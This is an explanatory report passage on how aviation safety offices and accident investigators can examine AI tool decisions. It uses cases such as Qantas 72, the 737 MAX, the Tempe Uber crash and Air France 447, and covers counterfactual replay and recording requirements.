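The alert may have been false, or the pump may have a defect that appears only when it is cold or vibrating, which a workshop bench test won't reproduce. The defect may also lie in a sensor or its wiring, in which case it is still on the aircraft. The airline might therefore return a defective pump to its stores, or send an aircraft back into service with the original problem. Even a needless replacement carries some risk, because mechanics can make mistakes when they fit the new part.

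If the alert came from a fixed threshold, such as low pressure for ten seconds, the mechanics would know which reading to check. A learned model may combine dozens of readings, so its alert alone may not show them where to look. If an explanation pointed to pressure swings during cold descents, the workshop could chill the pump and test it again. If it pointed to one sensor whose readings differed from its neighbour's, the mechanics could inspect the wiring before removing anything.

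Outcome monitoring is less useful here because once mechanics have replaced the pump, nobody can find out whether it would have failed. Where a failure would be harmless, the airline could leave some parts in place after an alert and count how many fail.

How much an explanation matters also depends on how the airline uses the tool. An airline that keeps all its existing inspections is no worse off if the model misses a failure, but one that uses the model to justify longer gaps between inspections may have no other chance to find the fault. EASA makes a similar distinction for tools that organisations use in their own work. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on the output without such checks.

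### Reports that nobody reads

The output of a tool that sorts safety reports is difficult to verify. Such tools are appealing because, without them, people have to search large databases and read the related reports one at a time (*Sequential Classification of Aviation Safety Occurrences with Natural Language Processing*, 2025). But fully verifying a ranking would still require reading all the reports.

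Suppose an airline receives 10,000 reports a year and its staff read only the 500 that a model ranks as most serious. Twelve pilots report the same confusing taxiway sign, but the model ranks their reports low because the sign has caused no injuries or damage, so nobody reads them. A controller can see a bad heading recommendation on the screen, but the airline's staff never see these reports and may not learn of the problem until two aircraft meet on the taxiway.

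Staff who checked a random sample of the low-ranked reports would probably miss the pattern. If they read 200 of the remaining 9,500, they would have less than one chance in four of finding any of the twelve, and a single report would not reveal the pattern. If an explanation showed that the ranking depended heavily on words for injury and damage, staff could search directly for hazards that pilots describe in calmer language.

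Accuracy figures can be especially misleading for this kind of tool. If one report in 100 describes a serious hazard, a model that labels every report as minor is right 99% of the time. *A Systematic Review of Machine Learning Analytic Methods for Aviation Accident Research* (2025), which covers 87 studies, lists unbalanced datasets and interpretable AI among the subjects that need more research.

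Authorities are already using such tools on a large scale. The FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) describes two linked systems, one for the agency's own staff and one shared with industry, which receives data from more than 200 operators. The software looks for patterns in flight data and safety reports, and the internal system includes an assistant that answers analysts' questions in ordinary language. According to the FAA, these methods can detect patterns that human analysts could not find at this scale. Analysts therefore can't confirm a finding by repeating the search by hand, but they can still read the reports behind it if the software lists them. The FAA acknowledges that AI systems used for safety "themselves become safety-critical components", but the paper doesn't report how many known hazards they miss.

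A dangerous pattern can go unnoticed for years. AIN's *In Wake of Crash, FAA Looking at Mixed Traffic at Multiple Airports* (2025) reports that the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found 15,214 close-proximity events between helicopters and airplanes at Washington National Airport from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of them, the aircraft came within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided there, killing 67 people. According to KION, the FAA had the raw data but did not analyse it until after the crash. No AI tool was to blame, but one that ranked these events low could have had the same effect, while giving the FAA the impression that someone had analysed them.

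The FAA then used machine learning, among other methods, to look for similar risks elsewhere. At Las Vegas, it found agreements that required helicopter operators to avoid arrival and departure corridors but did not define the corridors' limits, as AIN's *FAA Sees Results Targeting Hotspot Airports* (2025) reports. People can check and correct a cause like this.

The public account of a more recent case is less informative. The Independent's *FAA is turning to AI to reduce the number of close calls* (2026), citing Politico, reports that Palantir's software led the FAA to ban parallel landings at San Francisco after identifying safety issues, which the article does not specify. Without knowing the issues, an outsider can't judge whether the ban addresses their cause or when it would be safe to lift. The ban may well be justified, and the FAA may have explained it to the airlines.

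### Just culture and hidden reasons

Safety offices also depend on staff who report their own mistakes. Under the principle of just culture, an organisation does not punish people for honest errors, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The definition in EU law protects people whose actions, omissions and decisions are "commensurate with their experience and training".

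In *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence*, air traffic controllers Baumgartner and Malakis (2023) ask who is to blame if a controller receives a peculiar suggestion from a neural network and something goes wrong. They point out that controllers received no formal training in machine learning or its limitations at the time, so it would be hard to blame controllers for decisions that arose from it. They conclude that the organisation seems to be responsible for the "black box".

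With hindsight, a manager can fault a controller for either accepting or rejecting the tool's advice. If one controller accepts its advice about a heavy aircraft and the separation falls to 4 miles, the manager could say that the controller should have checked the climb. If another controller rejects good advice and the alternative also leaves 4 miles, the same manager could say that this controller ignored a tool that is right 999 times in 1,000.

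A fairer test is whether colleagues with the same training, looking at the same screen, would probably have done the same. This test doesn't require anyone to explain the model, because it concerns what the controller could have known at the time. If engineers discover six months later that the tool didn't account for weight, that is a reason to change the tool and the training, but it shouldn't affect how the controller is judged.

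More explanation will not always protect staff. If the screen had displayed "assumes normal climb", a manager would find it easier to blame the controller who accepted the advice, even if the controller had only five seconds to read it. Providers could be tempted to add warnings that shift responsibility to the user without improving decisions. A just culture has to consider whether the controller had time to use the information.

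Controllers are also less likely to file useful reports when the tool doesn't explain its advice. If a controller corrects bad advice before it affects the aircraft, there is no obvious incident to report. The controller can describe the advice but may not know whether it was an error or a sensible response to something that wasn't on the screen. If the provider also judges controllers by how often they accept the tool's advice, they have a reason not to report rejecting it. The safety office would then lose reports of the 790 errors that controllers caught.

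International rules give some protection. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) contains the version of the annex that applies from 26 November 2026. States must protect data from voluntary safety reports against use in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings, with exceptions for cases such as suspected gross negligence. For mandatory reports, the same protection is only a recommendation. It is less clear how these rules would apply to a log of accepted and rejected advice that a provider keeps to measure efficiency.

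Pilots' associations want humans to keep command, accountability and the final decision, according to de Vos (2026). IFATCA (2025), the international federation of controllers' associations, is concerned about accountability and transparency when AI is used in air traffic control. But keeping a human accountable could simply mean blaming the last person who touched the controls, who may have had the least information.

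Under Annex 19, each provider must name an executive who is accountable for its SMS and define which managers may decide that a risk is tolerable. ICAO says an organisation can delegate responsibilities but not accountability, so the provider can't pass its accountability for the tool to the controller or the supplier. The managers who approved the tool based on a 99.9% average could have asked for results by type of traffic, while the controller had only a few seconds to question the advice.

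## What must an accident investigator establish about an AI decision?

A safety office can study an AI tool across a million recommendations, but an accident investigator starts with one that had a bad outcome and must work back from it to something that someone can change.

Suppose the controller accepts the tool's advice and turns flight A left by 20 degrees. The turn keeps it clear of flight B, but a third aircraft, flight C, heavy with fuel for a long flight, is climbing across flight A's new track. When the tool gave its advice, flight A was cruising at 35,000 feet and flight C was passing 30,000. The tool predicted that flight C would climb at 1,200 feet a minute and be 2,200 feet above flight A when they passed six minutes later. Flight C actually climbs at 900 feet a minute, and the two aircraft pass 3 nautical miles apart horizontally and 400 feet apart vertically. This is a loss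 of separation, because the controller had to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

### Four questions about the output

The investigator needs to answer four questions about the tool:

1. What did it put out?
2. Which inputs and internal process produced that output?
3. Why did its developers design or train it to respond that way?
4. What change would prevent a recurrence?

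| Question | Evidence in the example | Can investigators answer it without explaining the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Recordings of the controller's screen and radio instructions | Yes |
| Inputs and process | Recorded traffic data and aircraft weights, and the model itself | The inputs, yes. The process only partly, by running the model again |
| Design or training | Requirements, training data, test results and the developers' reasons for their choices | Partly. Documents may show that the training data contained few heavy departures, but not that this led to the bad advice |
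| Remedy | Tests of a proposed change | Sometimes. The provider can stop using the tool for heavy climbs, but it is harder to show that a retrained model has lost the fault |

An investigator can learn what happened on one occasion from the output and the inputs, but a safety recommendation has to address something that could cause trouble again. Under the definitions in the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), a "safety issue" must be a characteristic of an organisation or a system and be able to affect future operations. A tool that overestimates how fast heavy aircraft climb meets that definition, as does a test programme that never checked for this, but a single bad heading does not.

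The bureau's recommendations describe the safety issue and leave the remedy to the recipient, so its investigators don't have to design the fix. But they must describe the fault well enough for an engineer to correct it, and be able to judge whether the correction is adequate. To do this, they usually need to know why the system responded as it did and what would make it respond differently.

### Bad advice and bad outcomes

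In this example the tool's advice was wrong, because following it led to the loss of separation. Correct advice can also contribute to a loss of separation if the controller doesn't know the reason for it. For example, the tool might advise a left turn to avoid traffic on the right, and a controller who doesn't know about that traffic might turn the aircraft right instead.

To tell these cases apart, the investigator can ask what would have happened if the controller had followed the advice exactly and on time. If the aircraft would still have come too close, the advice was wrong, and the remedy probably involves the model or its data. If they would have stayed apart, the investigator should look at the display, the training and the controller's workload, because retraining the model would not help.

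Both kinds of problem can occur in one incident. In the original example, the radar display showed the controller for six minutes that flight C was climbing slowly. An investigator would want to know why the controller didn't act on this, without assuming that either the tool's error or the controller's is enough to explain the incident.

Software can work exactly as its designers specified and still produce an output that is wrong for the situation. This happened in both of the aviation accidents described below, neither of which involved machine learning. The third case did not involve an aircraft, but it comes closer to the problem of a system that has to interpret what its sensors detect.

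### Qantas 72: a known flaw and an unknown trigger

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly pitched down, throwing almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The flight recorder showed that the elevators, the control surfaces that pitch the aircraft, had moved. The flight control computers had commanded the movement. The ATSB ruled out turbulence, the pilots, the autopilot and a fault in the elevators as causes.

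Investigators then traced the inputs. Three units supplied the computers with air data, and one had begun to send brief false values, or spikes, without marking them as invalid. Some were false values for the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too high, the wing can stall, so the computers respond by lowering the nose.

To guard against a faulty unit, the computers compared all three angle-of-attack values, though they normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the others, the computers ignored the new values and used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds. They then accepted the next values as valid, so a second spike at that moment could enter the average. In the first pitch-down, a spike of 50.6 degrees produced an average of 26 degrees, and the computers pushed the nose down. Airbus simulations confirmed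 that spikes of the recorded size could cause the recorded elevator movements.

Investigators never found out what started the spikes, though the faulty unit had probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. They considered software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and judged each unlikely. They had too little evidence to determine whether a high-energy particle had struck one of the unit's chips. The fault had appeared only three times in more than 128 million hours of operation.

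Airbus could still fix the problem because it knew how its computers would respond to the spikes, whatever had caused them. It redesigned the algorithm, and the operator's A330 fleet had an interim version by November 2009, according to an ATSB record of the safety action. Airbus also gave pilots a procedure for switching off the faulty source of data. When the spikes appeared on another Qantas A330 in December 2008, the crew did so within 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

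The manufacturer of the air data unit had fewer options because it did not know how the fault arose. It could do little to prevent the fault, so it worked on detecting it instead.

The investigation also could only partly explain why the flaw existed. Airbus had introduced it in 1991 and 1992 while revising the algorithm to fix a problem found in flight testing. Airbus's safety assessment had recognised that a false high angle of attack could cause a pitch-down, but had not identified two spikes 1.2 seconds apart as a possible cause. Nearly 20 years later, the ATSB could not establish exactly why the assessment had missed this. It could still recommend that designers examine how different inputs affect safety-critical software in each mode of operation, particularly when the software switches between modes.

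The case is somewhat encouraging for investigators of learned systems, because it shows that a useful remedy doesn't require a complete causal chain. But a similar flaw might be much harder to find in a learned system. An engineer could read the 1.2-second rule and see what would happen when the time ran out. If a neural network had filtered the data, it might have had the same weakness without containing any such rule. Investigators could still have reproduced the pitch-down from the recorded spikes, and might have discovered by trial and error that their spacing mattered.

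They would then have struggled to show that a retrained network had no other vulnerable pattern. After the redesign, the bureau said passengers, crews and operators could be confident that the same type of accident would not happen again. It could not easily have said this about a network that had only passed a new set of tests.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: an explanation that did not reach the crew

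The 737 MAX had a flight control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that automatically pushed the nose down when the angle of attack appeared too high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both accidents, a false angle-of-attack reading activated MCAS.

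A repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The official report's nine contributing factors included the decision to make MCAS rely on a single sensor (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019).

Engineers could easily explain MCAS's output because the system responded to a false reading as its designers had intended it to respond to a true one. An investigator who asked only which input had produced the output could have answered fully in one sentence.

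Euronews (2019) reports that investigators concluded nobody had told the Lion Air crew how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) likewise reports that investigators listed a lack of information about handling such failures alongside design errors.

Regulators lacked information too. In a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about MCAS. The group, which was responsible for pilot training requirements, then left MCAS out of its report. Manuals and training materials for US airlines also omitted it.

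Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, also investigated why Boeing and the FAA had considered the design acceptable. Its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) examines assumptions about how quickly pilots would recognise and react to a failure, and how much work an erroneous activation would create for them. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the finding that the assumptions about the crew's response were wrong. Nobody could have found this error by studying the software alone, because it concerned how pilots would respond to a failure.

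Boeing said that its revised MCAS software would activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never command more than pilots could override with the control column. The company also revised its crew manuals and training to supply the missing information.

The MCAS accidents show that a system can be fully explainable to its developers and still leave a crew without the information it needs. MCAS would have met a standard that required only that an engineer be able to account for its output. These accidents are not evidence that unexplained models cause crashes, because MCAS did not learn from data.

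### Tempe: what a log of changing labels revealed

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the car's software classified her and predicted her path.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
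|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
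| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no history of movement. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It delayed braking for one second because Uber, concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, had designed it to do so. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because braking within its limits could no longer prevent the collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the steering wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

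Earlier recognition could have made a difference. When the software first labelled the woman a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was a little under 50 metres away. By a rough calculation that ignores processing delays, the car could have stopped in about 42 metres within the system's braking limits.

The software's predictions were wrong, but the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone was distracting her. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce the impact. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address their complacency about automation.

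Two companies then simulated what could have happened. Volvo, which built the car, tested its own collision-avoidance system, which Uber's system had automatically switched off. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed.

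Uber recreated the crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the software to combine sensor data differently, keep the positions of objects after their labels changed, and allow for pedestrians crossing between junctions. It was also removing the one-second delay. The simulation therefore supports the new version as a whole but doesn't show which change was necessary. Uber also ran the test itself, so the result isn't independent.

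The NTSB account gives the sequence of labels but doesn't explain why the software switched from "vehicle" to "other", or from "other" to "bicycle". Software that recognises objects usually relies on learned models, so explaining those switches could have required explaining the model. Investigators could still identify an important fault without that explanation, because engineers had chosen to discard the tracking history when a label changed. Engineers could correct that choice even if the labels continued to change.

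This approach works when a system has separate stages and records what passes between them. If a single model had turned camera images directly into steering and braking, investigators might have had no sequence of labels to examine. They could have seen that the car did not brake, but would have had much less evidence of whether it failed to detect the woman, misjudged her path or chose the wrong response.

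Some recommendations did not depend on the details of the software. For example, the NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets US vehicle safety standards, require organisations that test automated driving systems on public roads to submit safety self-assessments, according to a letter from the agency (NHTSA, 2020).

### Replaying the loss of separation

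The simulations after the Tempe crash tested what would have happened under different conditions. Investigators can do the same for flight A with counterfactual replay. They run the tool's model on the recorded inputs, then change one input and see whether the advice changes. This fits how they already reason about causes. The ATSB counts a factor as contributing to an accident if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious.

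The results in this example are invented. Investigators first run the version of the model in use that day on the exact inputs it received. It should again advise turning flight A left by 20 degrees. If it doesn't, they may have the wrong version or be missing an input, or the model's output may be partly random. They need to resolve the difference before relying on any further runs.

They then make one change at a time.

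| Change to the recorded case | Advice from the replay | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| None | Turn flight A left 20 degrees | The replay reproduces the original advice |
| Remove flight C | Turn flight A left 20 degrees | Flight C's presence made no difference to the advice |
| Give flight C a typical weight | Turn flight A left 20 degrees | Changing the weight by itself makes no difference |
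| Replace flight C's predicted climb with its actual climb | Change flight B's level | The tool would have avoided flight C if it had predicted the climb correctly |

Next, investigators can raise the climb rate in small steps from 900 to 1,200 feet a minute to find where the advice changes. Flight C had to climb at 1,000 feet a minute to be 1,000 feet above flight A when they met. If the tool goes back to recommending the turn at about that rate, it is probably checking separation correctly, and the fault lies in how it predicts the climb.

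The recorded inputs help narrow down the cause further because they show whether flight C's correct weight reached the tool on time. If it did, investigators should next examine the training data and the developers' tests.

To find out how common the fault is, the investigators could replay 100 other heavy climbs and 100 ordinary ones, and compare the predicted climbs with the recorded ones. If the tool overestimated 85 of the heavy climbs but only six of the ordinary ones, they would have evidence of a safety issue that extends beyond this incident.

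Finally, investigators can test a proposed remedy. A retrained model should give safe advice in the original case, but that alone would prove little, because developers can train a model to get one known case right. The model should also do well on heavy climbs the developers did not use for training, and make no new errors where the old version was reliable.

### What a replay cannot settle

A replay can show that the advice depended on the predicted climb. To learn why the developers accepted a model that was bad at predicting climbs by heavy aircraft, investigators still need the training records and interviews with the people who made the decisions.

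Changing only one input can also mislead investigators. The model might have inferred flight C's weight from its destination, since long flights carry more fuel. If so, its advice would stay the same when investigators changed only the recorded weight, and they could wrongly conclude that weight had no influence. Changing the weight and destination together might change the advice. Investigators also have to avoid impossible combinations, such as a fully fuelled aircraft with the weight of an empty one. The model may respond strangely to these because its training data contained nothing like them, and such responses reveal little about the incident.

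Some systems don't allow every change in the table. Investigators can replace the predicted climb only if the tool calculates it as a separate value. If the model produces advice directly from traffic data, investigators can change the inputs but may have no predicted climb to replace.

A larger difficulty is that replay reproduces only the model's advice. If the tool had recommended changing flight B's level, the controller might have rejected the advice or issued it late, or flight B's crew might have been unable to climb. Investigators can simulate these possibilities, but they have to make assumptions about people and aircraft, as Volvo did about the woman's walking speed. A range of plausible simulations is therefore more convincing than a single successful one.

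Investigators have to choose changes that somebody can make and that would help in future cases, which rules out some changes that would have prevented the incident. For example, the aircraft would have stayed apart if flight C had departed two minutes later, but no one should recommend delaying long-haul departures by two minutes. Investigators can use the replay to inform this choice, but they still have to judge which changes are sensible.

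The supplier may be the only organisation with the computers and expertise to run the model, but it has an interest in the result. In the Tempe investigation, Uber supplied the playback of its sensor data. The NTSB could check some of it because Volvo's control modules had recorded much of the same information about the car's movement, but those modules did not record how Uber's software classified the woman. An investigator who relies on a supplier's replay should at least choose what to change in each run, watch the runs and keep the results, including those that point to a different cause.

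### AI tools used by investigators

Investigators may also use AI in their own work. *Implementation of Artificial intelligence (AI) in Transport Accident Investigations* describes tools that transcribe cockpit recordings and look for unusual flight paths. Ziakkas and Henneberry (2025) reviewed 61 articles in *The Challenges of Integrating AI in Aviation Incident-Accident Investigations*. They add that AI could simulate accident scenarios and draft reports, but warn that investigators may trust the results too much and can't see how some models produced them.

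Some of these outputs are easy to check. If a tool transcribes a pilot's words as "turn left", an investigator can listen to the recording. If it marks an unusual descent, the investigator can look at the altitude data. The tool saves time by showing where to look, but the evidence for the finding is the recording or the data.

Ziakkas and Henneberry also suggest that AI could detect stress or fatigue in pilots' voices. Suppose a tool gives a captain's voice a stress score of 87%. Listening to the recording again won't confirm the number, and a second copy of the same model would give the same score. Investigators could use the score as a reason to examine the captain's workload, duty hours and actions. If none of these supports the score, they should not report that stress contributed to the accident.

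The manufacturer, the airline and the other states involved must be able to challenge an investigator's finding. They may have evidence that contradicts it, and they can't test a conclusion that exists only as a model's output.

Investigators should take the same care when a tool finds nothing. A tool that searches 40,000 maintenance entries and reports no earlier sensor faults may have missed entries that describe the fault in different words. Before investigators write that there was no earlier warning, they should themselves search the records of the relevant parts and check how many known faults the tool can find.

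## What has to be recorded so that a decision can be explained afterwards?

An investigator can replay flight A's case only if somebody kept the exact inputs and the version of the model that received them. Engineers designed today's flight recorders and radar archives for other purposes, so the investigator may find neither.

### What EASA asks for

Two draft objectives in EASA's March 2024 concept paper cover recording. Under EXP-09, the applicant (the company seeking approval for a system) should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the end user. Under EXP-08, which adds alarms, the system should monitor whether its inputs stay inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether its outputs stay within their expected limits and whether its confidence is high enough. The recording should include the results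 of this monitoring.

EASA expects different people to use the data for different purposes.

| Who uses the data | What for | Crash-protected recorder? |
|---|---|---|
| The airline or air traffic service provider | Checking, as part of its SMS, that people are using the system safely | Not needed |
| The applicant | Detecting unexpected behaviour and drift across daily operations | Not needed |
| Official safety investigators | Reconstructing what happened before an accident or incident | Needed if the system is airborne |

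One recorder may serve more than one purpose. It need not be part of the AI system, and EASA often prefers a dedicated one.

Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue until the system stops. This suits a cockpit assistant that runs for one flight. An air traffic controller's tool may run for months without a break, so the provider also has to decide how long to keep the data.

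For everyday monitoring, the data should show the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour, and make it possible to follow trends. Investigators should be able to reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs, and find when cooperation between the system and its user failed. EASA notes that this may require recording the user's conversations with other people, or images of what the user does at the workstation. On an aircraft, the memory should survive a crash and keep its contents for a long time without power, and investigators should have help in finding it. The applicant should also supply the tools and documents needed to read the data.

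These objectives leave two gaps. EXP-08 includes the alarms in the everyday record, but the list for accident investigation doesn't mention them, so an applicant might keep them only in an unprotected recorder, which a crash could destroy. The larger gap is that the objectives mention neither the model's version nor its random settings, which an investigator would need to reproduce a sequence of inputs and outputs rather than only reconstruct it. With only the inputs and outputs, an investigator can see what advice the tool gave about flight A, but can't change flight C's climb rate and run the tool again.

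In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, part of a rulemaking task that it said it would base on the concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says organisations would have to keep traceable records to support oversight and investigations. The proposal would also bar certified systems from learning while in operation, and allow changes to a model only through a controlled and documented process. That would make replay easier, because the model would stay the same between updates. A second proposal would then apply the general rules to each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

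The other is a new draft of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03. In its announcement, EASA (2026) says the draft extends the paper to more AI techniques and to Level 3 systems, but does not mention recording. Some Level 3 systems would have no end user to interview, which makes recording more important.

### What a replay needs

The table shows what an investigator would want from flight A's case. The details are invented.

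| Record | In this case | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the model received them | Positions, climb rates and weights, with the time each one arrived | Whether flight C's weight was missing, late or present but without effect |
| Model version and settings | The model file's identifying code and the tool's target separation | Whether the replay uses the right model |
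| Random seed | The number that started the tool's random choices | Whether the advice was typical or a fluke |
| Confidence and ODD alarms | 71% confidence, no alarm | Whether the tool gave any sign of doubt |
| Display | The turn and the predicted separation, shown for 12 seconds | What the controller could have known |
| Human action | Advice accepted after 6 seconds, instruction issued after 9 | Whether the controller followed the advice exactly and on time |

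For the first row, investigators need both the raw radar data and the processed inputs the model received. Before a position reaches the model, other software usually removes errors, smooths the track and estimates the aircraft's speed. If an update later changes that software, the same radar data will produce different inputs from those the model used. Investigators still need the raw data to check whether the processing caused the error. They also need the time when each value arrived, since a weight calculated at 14:00 may not have reached the tool until 14:07.

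Some models also carry information forward from earlier inputs. For these models, investigators must start the replay early enough to rebuild that information, or the provider must save a copy of it at regular intervals.

Recording the model version takes little storage. A program can reduce a model file to a 32-byte code that will almost certainly change if any parameter does. Keeping the models themselves also takes little storage. A model with 10 million parameters takes up 40 MB at four bytes per parameter, so a supplier that released a new version every week for 20 years could store all of them in about 42 GB.

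A random seed is the starting number from which software generates a series of apparently random choices, such as those used by the genetic algorithm in the ARTIMATION experiment. If investigators have the seed, they can reproduce the original advice. They should then try other seeds. If 990 of 1,000 seeds produce the same advice, the fault probably lies in the model or its inputs. If only 12 do, the developers should ask why the tool depends so heavily on chance.

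### Air France 447: advice that nobody recorded

Investigators have had to deal with missing advice before. On 1 June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot had disconnected. Searchers recovered the flight recorders almost two years later from a depth of about 3,900 metres, and investigators could still read them.

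The A330's flight director is a pair of crossbars on each pilot's main display that indicate how to pitch and bank the aircraft. The pilot can follow or ignore them, so they are a form of advice. During the accident the bars disappeared and came back several times. The flight data recorder did not store their position. It stored the airspeed displayed on the left but not on the right, where the pilot flying was sitting.

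The French accident investigator, the BEA, had to calculate where the flight director crossbars would have been. It found that at times they would have directed the pilot to raise the nose, when recovering from the stall required lowering it. It could not establish whether he had followed them. In July 2011 the BEA recommended that regulators require aircraft to record the position of the crossbars and the flight parameters displayed on both sides of the cockpit. It also recommended image recorders that cover the whole instrument panel.

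ICAO has since addressed part of this problem. Its Annex 6 requires new types of large aircraft whose makers applied for certification from 2023 onwards to record what the electronic displays show and how the crew operate the switches. Manufacturers can still build older types without the equipment to record this.

The BEA could calculate the flight director's output afterwards because the flight director follows fixed rules. If a learned model had produced the advice and its supplier had not kept the version used, the investigators could not have recalculated it.

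### When the same inputs give a different answer

Even with a complete record, a replay may not reproduce the original output, because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Many models run on graphics processors, which divide a sum into parts and may add the results in whatever order they finish.

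The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the recommendation when two options are almost tied. If the tool scored the turn at 0.5000001 and the level change at 0.5000000, a second run might recommend the level change.

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent a language model the same request 1,000 times, with random choices switched off, and received 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups of varying size, and the group size affected the order of the arithmetic. After they rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, all 1,000 answers were identical. An AI assistant for safety analysts could have the same problem if it runs on a shared server.

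Developers can make the tool do its arithmetic in a fixed order, though this usually makes it slower. They can also record the scores of all the options the tool considered. If the top scores were nearly tied, an investigator will then know that a different answer in the replay doesn't necessarily mean the record is wrong.

Remote computing also makes it harder to know which model was running. If the tool runs on its supplier's servers, the supplier can replace the model overnight, and the air traffic service provider may know only that it used the current version. Under CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *prEN 18229-1*, the events an AI system should log include those that may indicate a substantial modification. The air traffic service provider can check whether its records are good enough by replaying an ordinary recommendation from time to time, before anything goes wrong.

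Records can also be destroyed before investigators need them. ICAO's Annex 11 requires air traffic service providers to keep their recordings for at least 30 days, and longer if they are relevant to an investigation. The US Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, destroys generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days, according to DOT (2026). Staff must store official records in a separate, approved system. If investigators asked in March what an AI assistant had told an analyst in January, they would probably find the answer only if somebody had saved it in that system.

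### How much data is too much?

The inputs to the controller's tool take little storage. If the tool receives 20 four-byte values for each of 200 aircraft every five seconds, they add up to 3,200 bytes a second, or about 276 MB a day and 101 GB a year.

A system that uses a camera has to record far more data. A flight data recorder that stores 1,024 twelve-bit words a second collects 1,536 bytes a second, or about 138 MB over the 25 hours that such recorders typically keep. Colour video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, at three bytes a pixel and 10 frames a second, takes about 62 MB a second. Over 25 hours that is about 5.6 TB, or 40,500 times as much as the flight data.

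An ordinary computer drive can hold 5.6 TB. But crash-protected memory has to withstand an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, so designers have good reason to store less. The table compares some ways of storing less, using invented but plausible settings.

| Method | Data in 25 hours | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed video | 5.6 TB | Nothing the camera captured at these settings |
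| Video compressed to 2 megabits a second | 22.5 GB | Fine detail that the model may have used |
| Uncompressed video of one minute around each of 20 events | 75 GB | Everything that did not trigger an event |
| Derived features: ten values for each of 50 detected objects, 10 times a second | 1.8 GB | Anything the model failed to detect |

Video compression removes detail that people are unlikely to notice but that a neural network may respond to. In a replay with compressed video, the network might therefore detect an aircraft that it missed in flight, or miss one that it detected. Designers could avoid this by giving the network the same compressed video that goes into the recorder, though the network might then perform slightly worse in flight.

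Cars already use event-triggered storage. A US rule from December 2024 specifies that their event data recorders capture 20 seconds of data at 10 samples a second, and NHTSA (2025) has proposed changes in response to petitions against it. A crash is a clear trigger. But if an aircraft's traffic-detection system fails to detect another aircraft and the two planes pass 200 feet apart, the system has detected nothing that would trigger it to save the video. Some triggers therefore have to come from outside that system, such as an alert from the collision-avoidance system or a sudden manoeuvre by the pilot.

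Recording only derived features has a similar weakness. A list of detected objects can show that the system did not report another aircraft, but not whether that aircraft was visible in the image. Investigators also can't test a retrained model on the list, because the new model needs the image.

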